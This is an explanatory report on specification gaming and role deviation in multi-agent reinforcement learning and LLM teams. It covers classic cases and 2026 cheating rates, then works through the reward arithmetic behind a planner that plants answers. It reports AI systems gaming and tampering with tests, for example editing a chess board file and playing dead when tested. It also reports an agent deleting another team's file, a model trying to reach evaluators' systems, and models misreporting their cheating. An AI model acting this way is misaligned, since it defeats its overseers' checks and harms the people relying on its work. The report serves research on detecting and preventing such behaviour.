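# Specification gaming and role deviation in multi-agent reinforcement learning and LLM-agent workflows

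## Specification gaming, agent teams and roles: the basic ideas

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the letter of a scoring rule but misses what the rule's designers wanted. For example, a student who copies a classmate's homework gets the marks without learning the material. AI systems find similar loopholes in the scores their designers set. In a team of AI agents, one agent can drop its assigned job or do another agent's job, and the team's score will not show this if the final answer is still right.

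### Policies, rewards and teams

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. After the system acts, a program or a person scores the action with a number called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the policy to make high-reward actions more likely. For a large language model (LLM), the situation is the text so far and the action is the text it writes next. On a maths problem, the reward is often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

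In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share one environment and learn their policies at the same time (*FairTest*, 2026). Each agent's reward depends on what the whole team does. Because an agent's teammates change as it learns, a habit that worked early in training may stop working later. If the team receives a single reward, it must be divided among agents, turns or messages, a problem known as credit assignment. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) questions whether a bare win or loss carries enough information to decide the division, and says an equal split rarely makes sense.

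Many LLM teams never train together. Developers write a prompt for each model and connect the models with ordinary code. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* uses "workflow" for a system like this, in which code fixed in advance directs the models and their tools. In the simplest workflow, each model call works on the output of the previous call. In another common design, an orchestrator splits a task, hands out the parts and combines the results. Anthropic reserves "agent" for a model that directs its own process, but researchers on multi-agent systems use it for any prompted model that holds a position in the team.

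In the general set-up of *Dr. MAS* (2026), a method for training LLM teams, each agent may have its own weights (the learned numbers that fix a model's behaviour), or all the agents may share one set of weights and differ only in their prompts. If they share weights, the agents are all the same model, so whatever it can do in one role it can in principle do in the others.

A team of two agents can illustrate most of what follows. The planner should split a question into parts, and the solver should answer the parts and return the final answer. Given the question "What is the capital of the country where Mount Kilimanjaro stands?", the planner should ask which country the mountain is in and what that country's capital is. The solver should answer Tanzania, then Dodoma.

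Many experiments on LLM teams train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples a group of attempts at the same question and gives each one a reward. An attempt's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and that of attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

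The score can be very simple. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) trained its first model by sampling 16 attempts per question and rewarding correct final answers and the required layout, without judging the reasoning. The equivalent for a team is an outcome-only reward, which is computed from the team's final answer alone, regardless of which agent did the work. Some papers call it a terminal reward.

### Gaming, wrong goals and incompetence

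In *Specification gaming*, a post for the AI company DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) gave the definition now in common use: behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They attribute the fault to the specification, not the learning algorithm. If a robot arm flips a block over when its designers wanted the block stacked, the algorithm has worked correctly, because the arm has learned the behaviour that was rewarded. The specification includes the reward for the final result, the training environment and any reward shaping (extra reward terms that guide learning towards a desired behaviour). Reward hacking, a narrower term, means specification gaming by a system that trains on a reward signal or acts to raise one.

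Krakovna and colleagues also concede that they have no objective way to separate gaming from a welcome surprise, such as the unexpected move that helped the program AlphaGo beat a champion at Go. The difference depends on what the designer wanted. If the designer of the planner and solver cares only about correct answers, a planner that answers the whole question by itself has found a good solution. It has gamed the specification only if the designer wanted the two agents to split the work, perhaps because the solver is cheaper to run or because a human has to check the steps.

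Goal misgeneralisation can look much like specification gaming from outside, but the reward is right and the learned goal is wrong. In the main example in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, and it trained beside an expert bot that always did so. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it, skilfully avoiding obstacles, while its reward went negative. Visiting the spheres in order and following the partner had led to the same path during training, and the agent had learned to follow the partner, although following itself was never rewarded.

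When the researchers in the same experiment flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place and pursued no recognisable goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls this kind of incompetence capability misgeneralisation. It explains that the label matters in practice because a better model of the world should help an agent that is only confused, but may help an agent with the wrong goal pursue that goal more effectively.

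The planner can fail in all of these ways. Suppose it trained only on two-part questions and now writes exactly two sub-questions for a question that needs three, although a small change to its prompt would make it write three. The answer is wrong and correctly earns zero reward. This is goal misgeneralisation. A planner that writes sub-questions unrelated to the question is incompetent. A planner that skips the split its designer wanted, answers the question itself and collects the full reward is gaming. Only gaming earns a high reward, so a quick check is to look at the reward when the bad behaviour occurs.

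The check can miss some cases of specification gaming. Suppose an agent is meant to answer from documents but learns in training to answer from memory. It earns full reward until the documents change, then fails, much as the sphere-following agent did. But the reward never required it to use the documents, so the specification was incomplete from the start, and gaming is the better description.

### Roles and the ways agents leave them

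A role is the job that a designer assigns to one agent in a team, including the limits on that job. *Improving Role Consistency in Multi-Agent Collaboration via Quantitative Role Clarity* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent by its language model, its written role description and its behaviour during the task. Role deviation is any behaviour that departs from the description.

Designers most easily leave out a role's limits. *Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) treats a role as a contract that lists what the agent must do and what it must not do. A planner told to split the question is still free to answer it as well. Only a clause such as "the planner must not state the final answer" reserves that work for the solver and so creates a division of labour. In an LLM team, both kinds of clause are just text in a prompt, and a model may ignore them.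 Yang and colleagues studied teams of a planner, an executor and a reviewer. They count a team as collapsed if all three agents act as solvers in the first round, each stating its own final answer.

Role substitution is a deviation in which one agent does work assigned to another, as when the planner answers the question. In workflows where developers prompt the agents but do not train them together, the literature calls this role overstepping. *Mind Your Own Role* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as overstepping if its behaviour includes anything that another role's instruction covers. The paper's example is a code reviewer who edits the code instead of commenting on it. Whether this definition identifies real deviations depends heavily on how well the designer wrote the instructions. If the planner's and solver's prompts both include "check the arithmetic", a planner that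 checks the arithmetic is overstepping under this definition even though it is doing its own job. An auditor should look for overlapping instructions before counting violations.

A lazy agent contributes almost nothing and still receives the team's reward. The 2018 report on multi-agent learning takes the term from Sunehag and colleagues (2017), who studied cooperative teams in which one agent had learned something useful and the other stopped exploring because its attempts disturbed the first. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found a counterpart in LLM teams, an agent that mostly summarised or copied what its partner had written. Laziness and substitution often occur together, because work that one agent leaves undone tends to fall to the other. But a planner can also take over the solver's job without either agent being lazy, as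 when the planner gives away the answer and the solver still works through the parts.

Role drift is role deviation that grows during training while the team's score holds or rises. Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026) coined the term in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?* for LLM systems made of several modules. In one of their cases, a planner learned to put answers in its sub-questions. Drift can be substitution, laziness or something else, as when the agent above stops using its documents.

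Role deviation is thus the broadest of these terms. Substitution and laziness describe what an agent does. Drift also implies that the setting is joint training, and overstepping implies that it is a prompted workflow.

### Why the final score cannot settle the matter

Here are four possible runs of the planner and solver on the Kilimanjaro question, with an outcome-only reward.

| Planner | Solver | Final answer | Reward | Roles |
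|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splits the question into two parts | Answers Tanzania, then Dodoma | Dodoma | 1 | Both kept |
| Writes "Dodoma" into a sub-question | Copies it | Dodoma | 1 | Planner substitutes, solver is lazy |
| Passes the question on unsplit | Works out both parts | Dodoma | 1 | Planner is lazy, solver substitutes |
| Splits the question into two parts | Answers Tanzania, then Dar es Salaam | Dar es Salaam | 0 | Both kept, solver makes an error |

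The first three runs get the same score, although the division of labour has broken down in two of them. A score on the final answer doesn't show which agent produced it, so a breakdown can go unnoticed when the answer is correct. In the fourth run, the division of labour is sound but the team gets no reward.

*Dr. MAS* represents a run as a list of steps, each with the text so far, the new output and the active agent. An outcome-only reward depends only on the final answer, so shuffling the agents' names would not change it. Logging the names does not solve the problem, because in the second run the log would correctly show that the solver wrote the final "Dodoma", although the planner had done the work.

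If the four runs form a GRPO group, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each of the first three runs has an advantage of about +0.58 and the fourth has about −1.73. Training therefore reinforces the two role-breaking runs as strongly as the run in which both agents did their jobs. It discourages the fourth run even more strongly, although its planner did nothing wrong. How this signal reaches each agent depends on the training method. ReMA, the two-agent method that Zhang and colleagues examined, spreads a run's signal evenly over every turn, so the planner's good split in the fourth run would be penalized along with the solver's mistake.

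A stricter answer checker would not help, because all three "Dodoma" answers are correct. For this reason, Cao and colleagues describe role drift as the "compositional form" of reward hacking, one that persists even when a program can verify every final answer. The loophole is that the reward doesn't specify how the agents should divide the work.

### Deviation without gaming

Some agents break their roles because they follow their role prompts badly, not because they are gaming. In their study of overstepping, Yang and colleagues ran a software-writing workflow called ChatDev with models that had not been jointly trained on the workflow's results. The agents still overstepped, and smaller models did so more often. Tasks with overstepping also took longer and produced worse software. Gaming should raise the score, so these results fit weak instruction-following better. This evidence is only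 suggestive, because difficult tasks might cause both the overstepping and the poor results.

The distinction affects the remedy. A planner that never understood its instructions may need a clearer prompt or a stronger model, whereas a planner that learned to break its role under an outcome-only reward is likely to learn it again if the reward stays the same. Telling them apart requires a role-fidelity probe, which tests whether an agent still does its assigned job, separately from the team's score. One such probe for the planner, which Cao and colleagues tracked through training, is the share of sub-questions that already contain the final answer. If the share is high before training starts, the prompt or the model is the first thing to check. If it starts low and rises with the reward, the planner is probably learning to break its role.

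## What the catalogue of specification gaming cases shows

In April 2018 Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, published a list of 30 cases in which a system had gamed its objective. She drew on earlier collections by Gwern Branwen, Joel Lehman, Catherine Olsson, Alex Irpan and others, and opened a form for anyone to submit more. By 2020 the list held around 60 cases, according to Krakovna and colleagues. One stored copy, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries. A later copy, which its host misleadingly titled *Goal Misgeneralisation*, has 69, the newest from 2023. In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, Krakovna put the number at over 70.

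Krakovna decides which cases the catalogue includes. A case qualifies only if it is clearly a hack and not just a poor solution, so a robot that walks badly does not count.

She later estimated that the list had taken her about ten hours, and she was surprised at how many people used it. She thought it helped that the cases were fun to read. She also found the list useful in arguments with people who hear about a single case, because they tend to say the designer could have closed that loophole. That reply is less convincing after 50 cases, each with a different loophole that looks obvious only in hindsight.

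### Where the score and the intent came apart

In the best-known case, the score rewarded a by-product of the task. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a video game about a boat race. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress itself, but the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The agent found a lagoon with three targets that reappeared after each hit, and it circled there, timing its laps to hit them just as they came back. Although its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, the agent scored 20 percent more on average than human players.

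Krakovna and colleagues class the targets as a shaping reward. Their list has a similar case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for staying upright and for getting closer to a goal, with no penalty for moving away. The bicycle learned to ride in circles around the goal. If, for example, each metre towards the goal earns one point, a loop that goes ten metres closer and ten metres back earns ten points every lap. If each metre away also subtracted a point, the lap would earn nothing. A shaping reward is called potential-based if it depends only on the change in some measure of the agent's situation, so that a round trip adds up to zero (leaving aside any discount on later rewards). Krakovna and colleagues warn that any other kind of shaping reward can change which behaviour is best.

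Faults in simulators account for many of the other entries. In a 1998 experiment by Feldt, an evolutionary algorithm repeatedly varied and selected candidate programs for landing aircraft. The score favoured landings that put little force on the plane. Some programs created forces so large that the simulator's arithmetic overflowed and recorded them as zero, which earned a perfect score. In another case, a simulated robot hooked its legs together and slid along the ground instead of walking.

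Krakovna and colleagues argue that cases involving simulator bugs are relevant to the real world because the underlying fault is a false assumption that the designer never noticed making. For example, the designer of a traffic management system may unthinkingly assume that the routing software has no security holes. In an LLM team, the tools and the code that connects the agents are an obvious place to look for such assumptions.

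Other systems exploited errors in how their behavior was judged. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using feedback from people who watched through a camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle. Software judges can be exploited in the same way. In 2019 Singh trained a classifier to tell pictures of a finished task from pictures of an unfinished one, and used its estimate of success as the reward. The robot was supposed to push a green object onto a red marker. Instead, it found an odd arm movement that the classifier rated a success with a probability of 1.0, although the object was not on the marker. The classifier's training data had included no failures of that kind.

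An entry about digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, matters more to an auditor. A researcher wanted to stop the organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, he paused the system, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and "play dead" there. When he randomised the inputs to make the test harder to recognise, the organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying, so some passed the test by chance. A role-fidelity probe has the same weakness if agents can tell it apart from normal work, or if it samples each agent only once.

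In some cases the system could tamper with its own evaluation. GenProg, a program that repairs software by mutating it, had to make a faulty program's output match a text file of correct output. It deleted the file and made the program output nothing, so the comparison found no differences. On another task, GenProg had to repair a sorting program, and the test checked only that the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which passed without any tampering because the test didn't check that the output contained the same items as the input.

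Krakovna's retrospective distinguishes reward gaming, in which the designer chose the wrong reward function, from reward tampering, in which the function is badly implemented or sits somewhere the agent can affect. She wrote at the time that no agent had yet taken control of the channel that delivers its reward, probably because agents had too few actions available.

LLM agents that can read and write files have far more opportunities to game a specification. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 edited the file that stored the board. It hacked the game in 88% of its runs and never won normally. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted hacks in 36% of 123 runs. Because the board file determines who has won, editing it has much the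 same effect as editing a reward directly.

### Cases with several agents or components

Only a handful of the entries involve more than one agent or component, and in several of those the agents are opponents. In one case, also cited in CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety: Specification in Machine Learning*, a program playing tic-tac-toe on a very large board made invalid moves far from where the game was being played. These moves made its opponents run out of memory and crash, and the program got credit for winning.

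Eurisko is a better guide to credit inside a team. Douglas Lenat built the program at Stanford to invent new concepts by modifying and combining old ones. Johnson (1984) explains in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that each concept was a record with labelled slots. The Worth slot held a number up to 1,000, which rose or fell as the concept proved useful or useless. In a war game, for example, the Worth of energy guns fell from 500 to 100 after simulated battles showed how easily armour stopped them. The My Creator slot held the name of the concept's inventor. At first this was always Lenat, but increasingly it was one of Eurisko's own heuristics (rules of thumb for making and judging concepts).

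During one run of Eurisko, Lenat noticed that the Worth of a new heuristic kept rising even though it did nothing useful. The heuristic found the concepts with the highest Worth and wrote its own name into their My Creator slots. Eurisko apparently scored a heuristic by the concepts credited to it, so these false entries raised the heuristic's Worth. They changed only the record of who had made the concepts, so a check on the concepts' quality would have missed the problem. If a team's reward depends on a log of who did what, the agents should not be able to write to that log.

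Credit was also hard to assign when it was honestly earned. In 1981 Eurisko designed the fleet that won a national tournament of the war game Traveller, after Lenat had spent weeks encouraging its better ideas and weeding out mistakes. He put the credit at about 60 percent his and 40 percent Eurisko's, and added that neither could have won alone. By that measure each deserves all the credit, because removing either would have lost the tournament. The 60/40 split was Lenat's judgement of the two contributions and could not have been calculated from the result.

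Agents can also game rewards for their individual contributions, which a designer might use to avoid the problem. In the list's robot-soccer case, which Ng and colleagues cited in 1999, the designers wanted a single robot to gain possession of the ball and gave it a shaping reward for touching the ball. The robot learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. CSET describes a captive dolphin in Mississippi that received fish for bringing litter to its handler. The dolphin hid litter in a corner of its habitat and tore off small pieces to trade one at a time. A planner rewarded for each sub-question has the same incentive to split the question into more pieces than the solver needs.

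In a 2019 hide-and-seek experiment by Baker and colleagues, teams of simulated hiders and seekers learned by competing in an area with movable boxes and ramps. Agents moved by applying force to themselves, and the simulator allowed this even when an agent was standing on a box and holding it, so seekers learned to "surf" on boxes to wherever the hiders were. Hiders learned to exploit the contact physics to push the ramps out of the play area. When there was no penalty for leaving the area, hiders in rare cases took a box and ran away with it endlessly.

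These exploits provide little evidence about roles, because none of them consists of one agent doing a teammate's job. They do illustrate a problem with assigning credit. If the hiders win because one of them removed the ramps, researchers cannot tell from the win what the others contributed.

The closest case on the list to role drift involves two neural networks that most people would not call agents. In 2017 Chu and colleagues studied a CycleGAN in which one network turned aerial photographs into street maps and a second turned the maps back into photographs. Part of the training objective was to make the recovered photograph match the original. An ordinary street map omits much of the detail in a photograph, so the second network should have had to guess at it. Instead, the first network learned to encode the missing detail in the map as a pattern too faint for people to see, and the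 second learned to decode it.

The second network recovered the photograph accurately by reading data hidden in what looked like an ordinary map, not by reconstructing the scene from what the map showed. A planner that writes "Dodoma" into a sub-question gives its solver the same kind of help. The CycleGAN result also suggests that reading the messages between two agents may not be enough to detect this help, since people could not see the hidden pattern. One possible test is to give the second network a map that the first did not make. If it then recovers much less, it was relying on something other than the map's visible content.

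### Rates for LLM agents in 2026

The classic cases are now history, and researchers have moved on to counting how often current models cheat. They have also updated the classification. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, surveyed the field and sorted hacks by what the model exploits:

- surface features that tend to go with high scores, such as length or agreement with the user;
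- shortcuts that reach an acceptable answer without the intended work, such as a guess with invented reasoning attached;
- the blind spots of a judge, whether a person or a model;
- the surrounding environment, including tests, logs and tools.

Wang and colleagues argue that all four have a common origin. A reward compresses many things that people care about into one number, so very different behaviours can receive the same score. A valid proof and a fabricated argument are equal in the eyes of a flawed checker, and training favours whichever is cheaper to produce. By the same reasoning, the planner and solver may settle on whichever of the three "Dodoma" runs is easiest to learn. (Whether a reward can be hacked at all has a formal definition, which depends on whether raising it can lower the true objective.)

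In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the rate as the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%. Rates can differ widely between models from the same developer. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs and its Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%.

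Gray Swan's idea of cheating is somewhat wider than specification gaming. It includes tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, but also crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in a build cache, a store of reusable files that several software teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

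Other researchers have used different measures. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reports the share of successes that involved cheating in its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) mainly studied how cheating passes between agents, but also measured how often it arose without an example to copy. Vaid told the agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted.

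| Source | What the rate is a share of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | All runs, averaged over 25 scenarios | 0.8% to 62.8%, depending on the model |
| METR | Successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more | At least 16% |
| Vaid | Agents in the first round, with no teammates' work to see | 33% |
| Palisade Research, as Ward reports | o3's chess games against a much stronger engine | 88% |

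These percentages cannot be ranked against each other. Suppose an agent attempts 100 long tasks, solves 42 honestly, passes 8 by cheating and fails the other 50. It cheated in 8% of its runs but in 16% of its successes. The second figure is more useful for deciding whether to trust a result that looks good. Palisade's figure is high partly because o3 had no realistic way to win honestly, so it does not carry over directly to a team whose agent is capable of solving its task.

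The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests, in which a model must find a hidden string of characters by hacking within set limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model sometimes attempted to cheat. A configuration error made one test impossible to solve. The model taking it kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's evaluation systems.

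AISI found no clear trend between a model's capability and its rate of cheating. This is compatible with the 2020 argument by Krakovna and colleagues that a stronger learning algorithm can find loopholes that a weaker one would miss, because a model that can find more loopholes need not use more of them. AISI thinks that the details of training, including alignment training, have a substantial effect, and the spread among Google's models fits that explanation. A team that replaces a model with a more capable one could therefore see the rate of gaming rise or fall.

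All of these rates include only the cheating that was detected. AISI used an LLM to monitor the runs and treats its counts as lower bounds. Asking the models could not replace monitoring, because they did not reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. NIST, the US standards agency, likewise cautions that its counts reflect what its review tool detected, not any model's absolute rate of cheating.

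*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in an existing set of command-line and coding tasks so that software can detect automatically when an agent uses one. Efroni chose this method because human inspection and LLM judges can both be unreliable. It makes the count of how often agents use the planted loopholes much more dependable, but an agent could still find a loophole that nobody planted.

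### The list as evidence

In her interview with AI Impacts, Krakovna called the evidence for specification gaming strong, but had a reservation about the examples from language models. Both judgements seem right. Dozens of cases, from many research groups and several kinds of learning algorithm, leave little doubt that gaming happens. The language-model entries are less convincing. For example, one says that Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened a user, and lists predicting the next word as the misspecified goal. It gives no evidence that the threat scored well on that goal, so this may have been an ordinary malfunction.

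The list cannot be used to estimate how common gaming is. Nobody recorded the training runs in which nothing odd happened, so the 60 cases might come from a thousand runs or from many millions. A larger collection does not help if it also omits those runs. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, gathers 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. An LLM classifier labelled 217 of them as reward hacking. That is 6% of the complaints, and it cannot be used to estimate the share of all agent runs that involve reward hacking.

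The cases are also a skewed sample. People submit what they notice and enjoy, so a burning boat going round in circles is more likely to be included than a planner that quietly answers its own question. The catalogue also admits only clear hacks, and whether role substitution is a hack depends on whether the designer cared who did the work. A curator who applied this rule strictly would leave out most cases of role substitution, however common they were.

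Even when a case involves several components, a summary can leave them out. In Johnson's account of Eurisko, one heuristic took credit for concepts it had not made. *Specification Gaming Examples* instead describes a "game-playing agent" that inserts its own name as the author of valuable items. A reader of that entry would see a single agent gaming a single score and have no reason to connect the case with credit in a team.

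A few entries involve correct answers. Ellefsen and colleagues evolved neural networks to sort mushrooms into edible and poisonous. The edible and poisonous examples alternated, and the networks exploited this pattern without learning any features of the mushrooms. Another system classified images by their location on the hard drive. Both would fail as soon as someone shuffled the data, so an ordinary test on fresh examples would expose them.

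Testing on new questions would not reveal that a planner has taken over the solver's job. If the planner is good at answering questions, it will answer the new ones correctly too, and the team's score will not drop. Lenat found the Eurisko heuristic by looking at a number inside the program, and researchers found the CycleGAN trick by examining the maps as well as the photographs. The 2026 measurements might not detect the planner's takeover either. They cover broken rules, exploited tests and tampering, so a run in which the planner did all the work would count as clean unless the rules included the limits of its role and somebody checked them.

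## Working out what the reward pays each agent to do

Before training starts, a designer can check whether the reward gives one agent an incentive to take over another's job. The designer lists what each agent could do, including what its role forbids, and estimates the reward for each option. If a forbidden option yields a higher reward than the permitted ones, the agent will probably learn to take it.

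### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They compare two reward functions. The true reward measures everything the designer wants, and the proxy is the reward that the system trains on. Write P(π) for the proxy reward that a policy π earns on average, and T(π) for the true reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

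P(π′) > P(π) and T(π′) < T(π).

In other words, switching from π to π′ would raise the score and make the result worse.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone at 1 and cleaning the other two rooms at 0, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot's only choice is which rooms to clean, because the one omitted room is never worth more to the owner than a room the proxy rewards.

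The second proxy also becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans the attic on half of days and otherwise does nothing, which averages 0.5 on both measures. Cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy but is worth 1 to the owner, so the random policy scores higher on the proxy even though it is worth less to the owner. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies that may choose at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same reward.

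The proof covers finite environments with simple rewards, but the result matters for agent teams because an LLM chooses its words partly at random. An outcome-only reward leaves out the roles. If the designer cares about the roles at all, the team could change its behaviour in some way that raises the score but makes the team worse by the designer's standard.

Training may never find that change. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked, and they concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts even excellent behaviours that the proxy scores badly and that no training run would find, such as a dishwashing robot solving climate change. A designer needs numbers to judge whether a particular reward will cause trouble.

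### An invented example: planting the answer

In this invented example, the planner writes abstract sub-questions, which the solver answers correctly 25% of the time. When the planner tries the whole question itself, it finds the correct answer 60% of the time. If it includes its answer in a sub-question, the solver copies it 95% of the time. Assume that the team fails if the included answer is wrong or the solver doesn't copy it. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

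A planner that keeps to its role receives an average reward of 0.25, compared with 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57 for one that plants. Suppose a large GRPO group contains equal numbers of attempts with and without planting. The mean reward is 0.41 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so the average advantage is about +0.33 for planting and −0.33 for keeping the role, which steadily pushes the planner towards planting during training.

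A penalty can remove the planner's incentive to plant answers. If the detector is perfect and each planted answer reduces the planner's reward by p, planting earns 0.57 − p, so p must exceed 0.32. If the detector catches only a share d of planted answers and wrongly flags a share f of honest sub-questions, p must exceed 0.32/(d − f), which is about 0.46 when d = 0.8 and f = 0.1.

The average can also hide the questions on which planting pays best. Suppose half of the questions are on familiar subjects and the planner knows far more about these:

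| Questions | Reward for keeping the role | Planner's own success rate | Reward for planting | Gain from planting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.25 | 90% | 0.855 | 0.605 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.25 | 30% | 0.285 | 0.035 |
| All | 0.25 | 60% | 0.57 | 0.32 |

A penalty stops planting altogether only if it exceeds the largest gain on any kind of question that the planner can recognise. A penalty of 0.40 looks sufficient on the bottom row, but a planner that can tell the two kinds of question apart would stop planting only on unfamiliar questions, because it would still gain 0.205 each time it planted on a familiar one. A designer should therefore measure success rates separately for each kind of question.

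Improving the solver can also remove the average incentive to deviate from the role, without any penalty. Keeping the role earns more reward on average once the solver answers more than 57% of the sub-questions correctly, so a solver that reaches 60% is good enough. As before, this holds only on average, and planting on familiar questions would still earn 0.855.

The figure of 0.32 also means that keeping the division of labour would lose 32 correct answers per hundred questions, so planting is a hack only for a designer who would accept that loss. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that suits this comparison. A policy is reward hacking if it is optimised for a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, but earns less true reward than that base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this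 definition as less strict than the one from 2022. For an LLM team, the natural base policy is the prompted team before joint training.

### When planting pays

Planting the answer raises the reward in the example partly because the planner's success rate is higher than the solver's, even after accounting for the times the solver fails to copy the answer. Agents that share weights can still differ in this way, because the planner reads the whole question, while the solver may see only an abstract fragment of it.

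The planner also needs access to whatever the solver would use to find the answer. If only the solver can open the documents that contain the answer, the planner has to guess, and its success rate may fall below the level at which planting an answer increases its reward. The solver's access matters too, because a solver that sees the original question can ignore a poor split and work from the question itself.

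Finally, the planner needs a way to pass the answer to the solver. A free-text sub-question works very well for this, while a form that limits the planner to a fixed list of operations would carry much less information. The solver can take over the planner's work without such a channel because it already writes the final answer.

Even when all these conditions hold, GRPO can reinforce only behaviour that appears in its samples. Planting is simple enough to appear by accident. A planner that sometimes mentions what it knows while splitting a question will produce a few planted answers, and these will receive higher rewards than the other samples in their group.

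### One reward for the whole team

The simplest way to reward a team is to give every agent the full team reward. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained LLM teams this way in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their version of GRPO computes a single advantage for each joint attempt and uses it to train every agent. They argue that a joint reward lets agents specialise as the task requires, without complicated prompts or a separate reward for each agent.

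In one of their experiments, two small models summarised Reddit posts, one briefly and the other in detail. The trained pair scored 94.5% on the reward's normalised scale, while two untrained agents working in parallel scored 23.2%. This is good evidence that a shared reward can teach a division of labour, but this reward, although shared, included a component that depended on the agents' roles. It measured the lengths of the two summaries and the ratio between them, so the team lost points if the agent with the brief summary wrote too much.

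In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, NASA researchers David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer propose two properties that an agent's individual reward should have. It should be "factored", meaning that a change in the agent's own behaviour raises its reward if and only if it also raises the team's score. It should also depend mainly on what that agent does, so that the agent can learn from it. A shared reward is always factored, but in a large team it is hard to learn from because everyone else's actions affect it as well. Wolpert and Tumer compare it to stock options. An employee of a small company can see how good work moves the share price, but in a large company the effect is lost in the noise.

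A shared reward can also produce lazy agents. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, explain this with a two-player football team whose reward is the number of goals it scores. Once one player has become the better scorer, the other's shots turn out worse on average, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting. That player then gets no practice and cannot catch up, which leaves the team with one striker even though the reward for each decision was accurate.

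Sunehag and colleagues tried to solve the problem by learning how to divide the reward. Their network predicts the team's future reward as a sum,

Q(team) ≈ Q₁ + Q₂,

where Q₁ depends only on what the first agent has seen and done, and Q₂ only on the second. The network trains on the team's reward alone. In a game called Fetch, the team earned 3 points when either agent picked up an object and 5 when it brought the object back. The network was never given separate scores, but it learned to attribute most of these events to the correct agent.

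That was not always enough. On a map where the two agents had to pass through a single corridor, one still became lazy if they had separate weights. When they shared weights and each received a label identifying it, they learned the task perfectly. With shared weights, anything one agent learns is available to the other, so it is harder for one to fall permanently behind.

### Paying each agent for the difference it makes

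A difference reward compares what happened with what would have happened without the agent. If G is the team's score, a is the list of everyone's actions and cᵢ is a default action for agent i, the agent receives

Dᵢ = G(a) − G(a with agent i's action replaced by cᵢ).

The default can be doing nothing, and Dᵢ is then how much the team's score would drop without the agent. Wolpert and Tumer call this the Wonderful Life Utility, after the film in which a man sees his town as it would have been without him. The second term doesn't depend on what agent i does, so the agent can raise Dᵢ only by raising the team's score. A difference reward is therefore factored, like a shared reward, but subtracting the second term removes much of the noise from the other agents.

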